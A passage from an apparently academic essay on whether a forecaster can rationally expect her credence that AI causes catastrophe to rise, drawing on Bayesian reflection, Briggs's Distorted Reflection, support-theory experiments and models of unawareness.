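The forecaster calculates her expected credence from her own opinions, which include an 80% credence that C is false in the few-or-many model. If she supposes that C is true, she gets a different answer. On that supposition, there are probably many hidden failure modes, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.20, or 0.875. The chance that someone finds one this year is therefore 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.3, or 0.825, and her expected later credence in C is

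0.825 × 0.275 + 0.175 × 0.0875 ≈ 0.242

If C is false, the chance of a discovery is about 0.544 and her expected later credence is about 0.189. When she weights the two expected credences by 0.2 and 0.8, she gets 0.20 again.

Hart and Rinott (2022) prove the general result in *Posterior Probabilities*. If a hypothesis is true, informative evidence will on average raise a Bayesian's credence in it, even though she expects no change on average without assuming that it is true. So the forecaster can consistently say that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, she expects to become more worried. She would be wrong to expect a rise without that condition, which is an easy mistake to make if she spends much of her time imagining futures in which things go wrong.

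A rise in her credence next year would also be weaker evidence for C than she might think, because even if C is false, someone is slightly more likely than not to find a new failure mode, and her credence will then go up.

Credence in a false hypothesis can also rise on average when there are more than two hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to catastrophe through escape, 10% to catastrophe through military escalation and 80% to no catastrophe. A certain warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing before either kind of catastrophe and a 10% chance of appearing if there will be none. If a catastrophe is coming through escape, she will probably see the sign and rightly become more confident that there will be a catastrophe. But her credence in catastrophe through military escalation, which is false in this case, will also rise on average, from 10% to about 31%.

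### What an outsider can foresee

Other people may be able to predict a rise that the forecaster cannot. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) shows that, under fairly general conditions, when two people with different opinions are about to receive the same evidence, each expects it to bring the other's opinion closer to his or her own. The conditions always hold when the disagreement is between two possibilities, such as few hidden failure modes and many.

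Suppose the forecaster has a colleague who is 80% confident that there are many. He agrees with all her other figures, so his credence in C is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 29%. He thinks there is a 78% chance that someone will find a new failure mode this year, while she thinks it is 60%. They therefore make different predictions:

| | Now | Her expectation for next year | His expectation for next year |
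|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence in C | 20% | 20% | 23.4% |
| His credence in C | 29% | 26.0% | 29% |

He expects her to become more worried, she expects him to become less worried, and each expects no change in their own credence. More informative evidence would make the predicted changes bigger. If they were going to learn for certain whether hidden failure modes are few or many, he would expect her to end up at 29% on average, and she would expect him to end up at 20% on average.

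If he is 80% confident because of something he knows and she doesn't, his prediction gives her a reason to raise her credence now. If they simply started with different opinions, his prediction follows from that disagreement and gives her no further reason to side with him. But if she comes to share his expectation about her future credence, she can't leave her current credence at 20%.

The limits on how far a credence can climb are also weak, as the possibility of an outsider with better opinions shows. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that, by a Bayesian's own reckoning, evidence rarely multiplies a small probability many times over. This is an advantage if there is good reason to believe the original probability, but otherwise it is a liability. In the paper's example, an analysis starts by giving a collision a small probability, which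 is then unlikely to become large even if the collision is imminent. Similarly, a forecaster at 0.1% can be confident that she will never be at 10% only because she is confident in the 0.1%.

### Slow learning and steady trends

The economist Basil Halperin replied to Carlsmith that updating in a predictable direction need not be irrational. People can learn about a process very slowly, especially when the process itself changes slowly, so they may revise their estimates in the same direction for years. His example is professional forecasts of interest rates.

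Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied those forecasts for 1981 to 2019, together with official forecasts of American economic growth. The errors in both sets had clear patterns. For example, the growth forecasts were too low for much of the 1990s and too high after the 2008 financial crisis. Farmer and colleagues also simulated perfectly Bayesian forecasters who had to learn how the economy works from the data as it came in. These forecasters made the same kinds of errors, which economists have often taken as a sign of irrationality.

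The cause was the simulated forecasters' starting beliefs. Farmer and colleagues ran further simulations in which they set the true process for interest rates themselves. When the forecasters began by underestimating how long changes in interest rates last, their errors followed the pattern in the real data. When they began by overestimating it, the pattern reversed, and when their beliefs were centred on the truth, there was no pattern. Those who started with wrong beliefs learned so slowly that they were still far from the truth after 70 years.

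Halperin is right that a long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that someone was irrational. The simulated forecasters' errors were predictable only to an outsider who knew the truth or could look back over the whole period. The forecasters themselves did not expect to be wrong in any particular direction. But a person who says she expects her credence in C to rise has noticed the pattern in advance and can correct for it.

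*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses people whose credence in serious AI risk creeps up over a long time without ever falling much. Critics sometimes tell such people to jump straight to where the trend is heading, but the same distinction implies that they should do so only if they expect further rises to outweigh the possible falls. The passenger on the river could have the same history if she were looking for a sign that might appear at any point. Her credence would creep up with every hundred yards, and at each moment it might drop to 0. Similarly, a forecaster who starts at 5% can consistently assign a probability of up to 25% to her credence rising to 20% in small steps.

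A steady fall can also be consistent with the reflection principle. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of the next 24 years and none after that, her credence in catastrophe is 21.4%. After a safe year it will be 20.6%. She is 99% sure that it will fall, but her expected credence is still 21.4% because there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe will raise it to 100%.

How often a forecaster's credence should change depends on how the evidence arrives. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a credence that goes up or down by one point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 100%. Starting from 20%, this takes 1,600 steps on average, or about three a week if the question is settled in ten years. Others objected that the result depends heavily on the model. If there is no evidence until the catastrophe happens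 or the danger passes, there may be no large changes for years. One respondent suggests that credence in a distant event is most likely to decline steadily, with occasional large rises when people learn of things that make the event more likely. On that view, a forecaster who raises her credence whenever someone finds a new failure mode should also lower it a little in the weeks when no one does.

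### When failing to find something is hard to interpret

The philosopher Kevin Dorst has proposed an exception to the rule against expected rises, though *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes the exception. In his example, Haley knows that someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, she will see a string of letters and blanks that she could complete into a word. If it landed tails, she will see a string that no word fits. She has seven seconds to look. Dorst argues that her expected credence in heads after looking should be higher than 50%. If there is a word, she may well see it and become certain of heads. If there isn't, she can't easily tell whether she has missed one, so her credence should fall only a little.

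Searching for failure modes has the same asymmetry. Finding one is clear evidence that it exists, but finding none could mean either that there are none or that the search missed them.

The standard Bayesian reply, which Dorst anticipates, is to look for the most detailed question that Haley can always answer. One candidate is whether she has thought of a word. Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. She then has a 25% chance of finding a word, which would raise her credence in heads to 100%. If she finds nothing, her credence should fall to 0.25/0.75, or a third. Her expected credence is then 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 50%, which is where she started. She can expect a rise only if her credence falls by less than this when she finds nothing. For example, if it fell only to 45%, her expected credence would be about 59%.

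Dorst's exception therefore applies only if Haley is reasonably unsure how much her failure to find a word should count. She may be, if she has only seven seconds and no idea how good she is at such puzzles. But if she knew from experience that she finds half the words, she could work out in advance that 45% would be too high.

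## Whether the later, higher estimate deserves trust

According to premise 4, the forecaster regards her later, more aware self as at least as reliable a judge of C as she is today. She might doubt this. If her estimate rises from 10% to 15% after a year of hearing about new failure modes, she may have corrected an estimate that was too low or distorted one that was about right. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem by testing how people's estimates for a whole category change when more or fewer of its cases are listed.

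### Lists that raise an estimate

A fault tree is a branching diagram of the things that could go wrong with a system. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 2012, first published in 1978) used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had seven branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and, last, "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for, but some of them saw a tree with three branches missing. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher, because that branch now included the missing faults.

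When branches were removed from the fault tree, students raised their estimate for "all other problems" far too little. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures in that category. Based on those answers, students who saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism should have put 46.8% there, but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still raised the figure by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but did not fully allow for what was missing.

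The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their view, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s stands for support, the judged probability of a hypothesis H is

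s(H) / [s(H) + s(not-H)]

Describing an event as a list of cases instead of in general terms, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases the event's support. Suppose the forecaster's support is 1 for "AI causes catastrophe" and 9 for "AI does not cause catastrophe", so she gives catastrophe a probability of 1/10, or 10%. If someone describes it as "catastrophe through escape, through a pathogen or in some other way", its support might rise to 1.5. Her estimate would then be 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, although the two descriptions cover the same outcomes.

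Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among 59 junior doctors at Stanford, whom they asked about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they put "none of the above" at 50%. The other half had a list that split appendicitis and two kinds of infection out of "none of the above", and their average probabilities for these four options totalled 69%. The longer list also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

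Another experiment tested 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. They read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each of them estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
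| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. Each group also gave its outcome a higher probability than the published frequencies supported.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half to estimate the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. The exaggeration appeared only when people weighed one specific outcome against several unlisted ones.

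Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced auditors from large international accounting firms judged how likely certain explanations were in a client's case. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together were equivalent to it more than doubled its perceived likelihood.

### Lists that lower an estimate

A longer list doesn't always raise an estimate. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues varied whether the listed cases were typical of their category. Listing typical cases had no effect, and listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. They argue that people judge a category by the instances it brings to mind. Someone who hears "disease" already thinks of cancer and heart disease, so mentioning these adds little. But someone who hears "cirrhosis, diabetes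 or any other disease" may judge the category mainly by the rarer diseases listed.

Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that extra detail could make an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily think of the details themselves. They argue that a complicated description takes effort to understand, and that people treat this effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

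The numbers attached to a list matter too. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told several hundred people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a certain infection from a flea bite. The participants then marked how likely infection was on a slider with no numbers on it, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. They had read different details about the fleas:

| Details in addition to the 58% | Average rating |
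|---|---|
| One type of flea causes the infection | 56 |
| Seven types of flea cause it | 61 |
| Seven types cause it, with the probability for each | 48 |

Naming the seven fleas raised the rating, as support theory predicts, but adding that each flea infected only about 8% of people lowered it. In a later experiment, people read that a medicine gave 70% of users a headache by acting on one protein. They rated a headache as less likely if they also read that the medicine gave a further 0.001% of users a headache by acting on a second protein.

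Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. The average rating fell again when people saw the separate probabilities, but most people still answered close to 58 and a minority answered far lower. Some of that minority had overlooked the total, and others had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them. People who mentioned the 58% in their explanation showed no sign of the effect. Ingendahl and colleagues think the effect is real but results at least partly from a few people having trouble with the numbers.

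These results give the forecaster reason to expect errors in both directions. New failure modes that are typical of what people fear from AI might leave her estimate unchanged or raise it. Ten atypical ones with a probability of 1% each might make C seem very unlikely, although the probability that one of them happens is 10% if no two can happen together. She can avoid that mistake by adding the probabilities.

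### Correction or distortion

Most of these experiments show that people's estimates are inconsistent without showing which estimate is best. In the case of the young woman, 50% and 69% can't both be right, but the doctors' answers don't reveal her illness. The heart attack case is more informative because the estimates could be compared with published frequencies, and the doctors who were asked about a specific outcome overestimated it.

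A forecaster who adds up scenarios is likely to make both mistakes at once. She may overestimate the probability of each listed scenario, as the doctors in Tel Aviv did, because she compares it with a vague alternative in which nothing goes wrong. She may also underestimate the probability of unlisted scenarios, like the students with the shortened fault tree. Her total of 9% might therefore be too high for the three scenarios on her list and still too low for C. When someone describes a new failure mode, it moves from the part she underestimates to the part she overestimates, so a longer list could take her estimate from too low to too high without ever making it accurate.

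Redelmeier and colleagues think a list can affect people in two ways. It can remind them of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw their attention to possibilities they had already considered. If the forecaster expects to be reminded, she already knows that her estimate leaves something out, and she should raise it now by adding a residual. If she expects only to pay more attention to the same possibilities, she will learn nothing about AI from the rise in her estimate, and she should discount it.

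The forecaster can test for the second kind of rise by following the advice Redelmeier and colleagues give doctors, which is to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. Her reading will probably describe C in more and more detail but leave "no catastrophe" as a single item, so she could list ways things might go well, such as developers catching a dangerous system in testing or an early accident leading governments to impose strict controls. In the example with support scores, unpacking C alone took her from 10% to 14%. If unpacking the alternative raised its support from 9 to 12, her estimate would fall back to 1.5/13.5, or about 11%. That would give her reason to think that most of the rise came from the lopsided description.

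### Later selves who are not experts

Philosophers have also described people who shouldn't trust their later credences, and Briggs sorts these cases into six types. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows he is about to take it expects to become that confident, but this gives him no reason to believe now that he can fly. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this dinner and remember only how often she has spaghetti, which is one night in ten. Her credence that she ate it tonight will then be 10%, but it shouldn't be that low while she is eating it.

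Another apparent counterexample is less convincing. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. According to the reflection principle, she should become more doubtful now. Briggs agrees, even though the scientist does not yet have evidence against her hypothesis, as long as she expects her later doubts to rest on evidence that is true and not misleading. A forecaster is in the same position if she knows that most people become more worried after a year of studying AI and thinks they are right to. If she thinks they are mistaken, she is more like the person about to take LSQ.

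Briggs gives the example of a person who may enrol at a university where every professor thinks that people can choose what to believe. He is undecided about whether God exists, but he expects to be 90% confident of it if he goes there. Whether that should affect his opinion today depends on whether he thinks the university would ruin his judgement, teach him to notice evidence he has been missing, or do some of each, perhaps by showing him real evidence and leading him to overrate it. A forecaster about to join an organisation where everyone works on AI risk could think of her new job in any of these ways.

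### Briggs's correction

Briggs argues that a person must obey the reflection principle if she is certain that she will conditionalise on true evidence. Hardly anyone is certain of that, so Briggs also gives a formula, called Distorted Reflection, for people who expect to make mistakes:

P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r − D_r

The left-hand side is a person's present credence in A on the supposition that her later credence will be r. D_r is the amount by which she expects r to exceed, on average, the credence that her evidence would then support. If she expects r to be too low, D_r is negative. If she expects no error on average, D_r is zero and the formula becomes van Fraassen's.

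Briggs works through the example of Persi, a magician. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and you are 90% sure that Persi knows how it landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says that it landed heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so his statement supports a credence of 95%. Your later credence will be 100%, which makes D_r 5 percentage points. Supposing that you will be certain of heads, you should therefore give heads a credence of 95% now.

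The forecaster can use the formula in the same way. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be at 5% or 20% next year. If she is at 5%, she expects that figure to be sound. If she is at 20%, she thinks it equally likely that she will have heard of failure modes that justify 20% or read frightening stories that justify only 10%. D_r for 20% is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, so her credence in C today, supposing she will be at 20%, should be 15%. Her overall credence today should be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15%, or 10%.

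Her expected later credence is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%, or 12.5%. She can therefore expect a rise of 2.5 points without being inconsistent, because that is exactly how far she expects next year's figure to be too high on average. In general,

present credence = expected later credence − expected distortion

A forecaster who puts the probability that AI causes catastrophe at 10% today, and expects to put it at 15% next year, must think that next year's estimate will be 5 points too high on average. So she can't treat the expected rise as a sign that AI is more dangerous than she now thinks.

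The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it applies whether or not her later credence results from conditionalising. But to work out D_r, she has to say what might cause the later figure and how much each cause would justify. If the cause is a failure mode nobody has thought of yet, she can describe it only in general terms, such as "a new failure mode that experts take seriously".

Some forecasters may not know in which direction they will err. Briggs discusses Rational Joe, a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who thinks he is as likely to overrate his evidence as to underrate it. His expected errors cancel out, so he satisfies the reflection principle even though he doesn't think he is infallible. The experiments on lists might leave a forecaster in Joe's position. If she doesn't know whether a longer list will make her overestimate or underestimate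 C, the possibility of bias alone doesn't justify expecting her estimate to rise.

Briggs also reinterprets the bets that cost the forecaster 10 cents. Someone who expects to take LSQ would lose money in the same way, by selling bets that she can fly at a low price today and buying them back at a high price while drugged. Briggs calls this self-doubt, as distinct from incoherence. Believing both A and not-A is incoherent, but a person who suspects that she has contradictory beliefs is only doubting herself, and may have good evidence for it. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to be misled next year can expect to make a bad bet then without having inconsistent credences today.

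### Gut reactions

Carlsmith imagines a person who puts the probability of doom at 18% but would put it at 50% if she met a frightening GPT-6. She is predicting a gut reaction. She already believes the system will probably be very capable, so meeting it would tell her little she didn't expect. Whether she should trust the reaction depends on how much more likely she would be to have it if C were true than if it were false.

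Suppose the forecaster, who is at 10%, is about to watch a demonstration in which an AI system deceives the people testing it. She thinks there is a 90% chance that she will be alarmed if C is true and a 60% chance if C is false. Being alarmed would then justify a credence of

0.10 × 0.9 / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If she expects the alarm to take her to 30%, she should expect that figure to be about 16 points too high. If she would be just as alarmed whether C was true or false, her alarm would justify no change. Briggs reaches the same result for the drug. If taking LSQ has no bearing on whether people can fly, learning that you will be 99% confident should not change your credence.

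A gut reaction can also make up for an earlier failure to take something seriously. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a father of toddlers has a vasectomy to avoid giving in to a later wish for another child. He trusts his present judgement partly because the sleepless nights are fresh in his memory. The forecaster might likewise think she has never properly imagined an AI system more capable than she is, and that seeing one would help her judge what it could do. If so, she has reason to think her 10% is the less reliable figure, and she should move some of the way towards the later one now.

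A year in which AI systems help her with her work and nothing goes wrong would also produce a gut reaction, probably a reassuring one. If she expects to trust her alarm but dismiss her reassurance, she needs a reason for treating them differently.

### Whether the exclusion of interference makes the principle trivial

Awareness Reflection applies only when a person expects nothing but their awareness to change, so it doesn't apply if they expect epistemic interference. Steele and Stefánsson think there is no general rule for how credences should respond to new possibilities, so a person can't detect interference from the size of a change. A jump from 10% to 60% might be a sound response to a new idea, while a move from 10% to 11% might be the effect of a drug. The person has to look at the process that leads to the new credence. Besides drugs, Steele and Stefánsson mention what the philosopher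 Laurie Paul calls transformative experiences. For example, someone might come back from an arts festival with a fundamentally different belief system that is neither better nor worse.

This clause could make the principle trivial. If interference means anything that makes the forecaster unwilling to defer, the principle requires only that she defer to the people she is willing to defer to. Whenever someone told her to raise her 10% estimate, she could reply that next year's 15% will be the result of interference.

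But every norm about trusting experts has an exception of this sort. Brian Hedden, a philosopher whom Steele and Stefánsson cite, argues that reflection principles are cases of a general rule to defer to people who are experts relative to oneself. People should believe a good weather forecaster unless he is drunk, for example, and this advice is still useful because they can usually tell whether he is drunk without looking at his forecast. The AI forecaster should likewise be able to say what will go wrong with her judgement without mentioning the estimate she expects to reach. She might expect to read only alarming stories, or to work for an employer that will reward her for being worried. She should apply the same standard if she expects her estimate to fall. If a year of reading only alarming stories would be interference, so would a year of reading only company press releases.

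A related argument about preferences suggests a way to check whether she really distrusts her later self. Suppose the man choosing between the beach and the couch prefers the beach, but predicts that he will prefer the couch once he becomes aware of the missing kind of weather. Steele and Stefánsson point out that he should be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home. That seems irrational, because he would be paying to decide with less awareness. Paying would make sense only if he expected something other than greater awareness to change his mind.

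Suppose the forecaster will be in charge of an AI company's safety budget next year, and she can sign a binding rule today that prevents her from acting on next year's estimate of C. If she expected to be on LSQ, she would sign. If she would rather leave her later self free to decide, she seems to trust that self's judgement, and she can't easily dismiss the later estimate as the product of interference. Refusing to sign wouldn't prove that she trusts it, since she might want to stay flexible for other reasons, such as the chance of new evidence. But her refusal would be hard to justify if she believed that greater awareness would mainly mislead her.

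The clause also weakens the principle without making it trivial. The expectation form strictly requires her to be certain that a whole year will pass without interference, and nobody can be. But Briggs's formula shows that she can come close enough. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of interference that would raise her estimate by 20 points, the expected distortion is one point. That could explain an expected rise from 10% to 11%, but not one from 10% to 15%.

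Briggs measures distortion against the credence that a person would reach by conditionalising, but there is no such credence for a failure mode outside that person's algebra. The right comparison for next year's figure is the credence of the more aware but otherwise identical self to whom Steele and Stefánsson would have her defer. They give no method of calculating that credence, so she has to estimate it, and two sensible people could disagree about the answer.

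### Doxastic crises

Some changes of mind are neither clearly corrections nor clearly distortions. Pettigrew allows several rational responses to the same evidence, so a person's own credences are no more rational than the other permitted ones she might have had. They have authority for her only because she "inhabits" them, or sees the world through them. Illness, bereavement, political upheaval or the thought that her starting point was somewhat arbitrary can make her step outside her beliefs and reconsider them. Pettigrew calls this a doxastic crisis, and the person need not return to her old credences afterwards.

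He thinks that new possibilities cause these crises more often than new evidence does, because people have usually considered beforehand what evidence they might get, while a new possibility takes them by surprise. In an extreme case, hearing for the first time that the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with everyone's memories, could make someone doubt nearly everything she believes.

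Pettigrew also describes how a discovery can expose a flaw in someone's earlier credences. The man who gave a credence of one third to each of three possibilities, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, is willing to pay £1 for a bet on each that returns £3 if it is true. If he buys all three bets, he can never gain, because he breaks even if one of the three possibilities is true and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist, which he had never considered. Once he hears of leftists, he can see that he should not have divided all his credence among the first three possibilities.

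A forecaster who treated her list of failure modes as complete has the same flaw. She can notice it before anyone thinks of a new failure mode, by recognising that the list may be incomplete. The usual cause of a crisis is the realisation that one would have started with different credences, but she doesn't have to wait for that either. She can ask today whether she would have started with a higher estimate if she had known that people would think of ten more failure modes. If so, she already has a reason to raise her estimate.

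Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that some discovery will cause a crisis this year, after which she will settle on a 25% probability of catastrophe. Otherwise she expects to stay at 10%. Her expected credence is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10%, or 16%. If she thinks the crisis would improve her judgement, she can't stay at 10% now.

Moving to 16% is enough only if a year without a crisis would bring her back down to 10%. But she might think that such a year would show only that nobody had come up with the right idea yet, and so stay at 16%. Her expected credence would then be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 16%, or 19.6%, and she would have to move again, with the adjustments stopping only at 25%. If she trusts the view she would have after a crisis, and the absence of a crisis would be no evidence about C, she should adopt that view now.

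On Pettigrew's account, psychology determines when credences lose their authority, so someone who expects the crisis to leave her at 25% might reply that it would only switch her from one reasonable opinion to another. But such a switch could go either way, so she has to explain why she expects to end up at 25% rather than 4%. If the reason is that she has been ignoring something, she can take it into account now. If the reason is that a long list of scenarios will frighten her, she is predicting that her judgment will be distorted.

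The explanation might also be harmless. She might expect to lose confidence in her starting point and adopt her colleagues' 25%, which she considers as reasonable as her 10% but no better supported. Then she can consistently expect her credence to rise to 16% on average while keeping it at 10% today. In Briggs's terms, the 25% is 15 points too high by her present standards, though she wouldn't think it irrational to hold. Her prediction is about whose opinion she will share next year, so it gives her no reason to think AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

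## Knowing that some failure modes have not been conceived

Premise 3 says that the forecaster can form an expectation of her later credence in C, the proposition that AI causes catastrophe, without naming what people will discover. Her only reason to expect new failure modes to change her credence is that she knows her list of them is incomplete, even though the gaps might seem to put the expectation out of reach by making her average over discoveries she can't describe.

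### A forecaster who suspects nothing

Suppose a complacent forecaster gives C 10% and has never suspected that her list of failure modes is incomplete. She expects no discoveries, so she is certain that greater awareness won't change her credence. Her expected future credence is therefore also 10%, and she trivially satisfies the reflection principle.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives the example of a British governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting it to raise his payoff from −2 to −1. Local people breed cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escape, and his payoff falls to −5. He saw no value in experimenting because he was certain of a model of cause and effect that left out breeding. The surprise makes him revise his model, but he is then just as certain of the new one. An agent like this can abandon their beliefs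 many times without considering that their current ones might be incomplete.

A wary forecaster has the same list and the same 10%, but she suspects that there are failure modes she hasn't thought of. She thinks there is a 40% chance that discovering one will raise her credence to 20% next year, and that otherwise it will stay at 10%. Her expected credence is 14%, so she has to change either her forecast or her current credence. The argument against an expected rise therefore applies to her only because she is consciously unaware. The complacent forecaster doesn't violate reflection, but that doesn't make her more rational. If the complacent forecaster's list has grown every year for five years, she is making a different mistake by ignoring evidence that it will grow again.

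### Beliefs about what one cannot describe

Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that on the standard logical account of belief and awareness, a person cannot believe that there are propositions she is unaware of, so nobody can be in the wary forecaster's position. They argue that she can still have inductive support for the claim that such propositions exist. She remembers being unaware of things she now takes for granted, and she can see that other people are unaware of things she knows about, so she is probably still unaware of some things herself.

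The policy-maker considering solar geoengineering reasons similarly. Steele and Stefánsson use a subjective catch-all to represent what she may have missed, and think she can judge it much as she would any vaguely described outcome. She knows that nobody has tried to cool the planet on this scale, and that major new technologies have had unforeseen effects before, which tended to disrupt natural and social systems. She therefore has some reason to expect effects she can't yet describe, and to expect them to be bad.

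Her choices can reflect both how likely she thinks the catch-all is and how good or bad she expects it to be, so they don't always reveal the probability alone. Suppose she gives 80% to the outcomes she can describe, which are worth 10 on average compared with doing nothing, and she still decides against geoengineering. If she is maximising expected value, she must value the catch-all at less than −40, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0. But if she gave the catch-all 40%, any value below −15 would explain the same decision. The AI forecaster needs to separate the catch-all's probability from its value, since only the probability belongs in her credence in C.

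Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, separate a decision-maker's degree of belief that she will discover an unknown consequence from her utility for consequences that she can't imagine and that may not exist. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Karni and Vierø interpret this utility as how much she likes being surprised in general. Steele and Stefánsson think that is too narrow, because the policy-maker's pessimism rests on the history of technology. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends the model to many periods, which suits a forecaster who expects new failure modes every year.

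A cautious choice may also reflect a dislike of the unknown. Walker and Dietz call this ignorance aversion in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (2011). In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), Grant and Quiggin treat the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people who may face unpleasant surprises. A forecaster who follows it might support strict rules for AI companies while giving C the same 10% probability as a colleague who opposes those rules.

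Halpern and colleagues add conscious unawareness to their own model with two quantities. The agent gives each action a probability of producing a surprise, ξ, and she gives a single value, v*, to learning something she could not have foreseen. The action is then worth

ξ · v* + (1 − ξ) · (its expected value if there is no surprise)

She revises ξ as she learns more, but she can't say what the world would look like after a surprise. The wary forecaster's estimate has the same structure, with 40% in place of ξ and 20% in place of v*. The model shows that she can use such numbers consistently without having to describe any discovery. But it gives no method for choosing them, and Halpern and colleagues call v* the agent's "best guess".

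### Estimating the residual from past discoveries

A record of past discoveries could help a forecaster estimate how likely a new failure mode is to be found. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) adapts a rule that statisticians developed for predicting the discovery of new species. A forecaster can't name a failure mode she has never heard of, but she can refer to it by when it will be discovered. She can then have a credence that the next report of an AI failure will describe a new failure mode, or that the report after it will describe the same one again.

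Suppose she has read T reports, which describe k different failure modes. Under the rule, the probability that the next report describes a new one is

(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

The probability that it describes a particular failure mode she has already seen n times is (n − α) / (T + θ). Here θ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how strongly past novelty leads her to expect more. Setting α = 0 and θ = 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

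If she has read 20 reports describing eight failure modes, and sets α at 0.5 and θ at 1, the chance that report 21 describes a new one is 5/21, or 23.8%. If it does, the chance for report 22 will be 5.5/22, or 25%. If it doesn't, the chance for report 22 will be 5/22, or 22.7%. The weighted average of these is 23.3%, which is the credence she should have today that report 22 will describe a new failure mode. This credence satisfies the reflection principle, even though it concerns failure modes that nobody has conceived.

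To get a residual from this, she needs another assumption. She might assume that if AI causes a catastrophe, the chance that it does so in a way missing from her list is the same as the chance that the next report describes something new. If that chance is q, the scenarios on her list account for a share of 1 − q of her credence in C. With a listed total of 9%, C is therefore 9% / (1 − q). The table keeps θ at 1 and varies α:

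| α | Chance that the cause is new | Residual | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 23.8% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.9 | 39.0% | 5.8% | 14.8% |

The largest residual is about twelve times the smallest, even though every row uses the same record. Schipper shows how to work out a person's α and θ from her choices, so these numbers describe her opinion and may not be good estimates. He favours this subjective approach partly because human history is short and offers limited data on novelty.

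The rule also assumes that the same kind of process produces every report, so that the order in which old and new failure modes appear carries no information. That is doubtful for AI, because the systems and the number of people looking for faults change from year to year. A burst of new failure modes might mean that many more remain, or only that a laboratory has hired a large testing team.

The estimate also depends on how the forecaster groups failure modes. If she combines her eight into four broader ones, the chance that the next report describes a new one falls from 23.8% to 3/21, or 14.3%. And none of the 20 reports describes a catastrophe. Most new failure modes might be minor, in which case she could be nearly certain of finding more and still need only a small residual. But a catastrophe might also have causes unlike those of everyday failures, and then her residual should be larger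 than the record suggests. The record therefore supports having some residual more strongly than it supports any particular size.

### Whether the expectation is defined

A critic can accept these models and still deny that the forecaster has an expected credence in C. She would normally calculate one by listing everything she might learn, giving each item a probability and averaging the credences she would have after learning each. She can't list failure modes she hasn't conceived of. Schipper's rule gives her the chance of discovering one, but not how the discovery would change her credence in C. If she has no credences to average, her expected credence is undefined and premise 3 is false.

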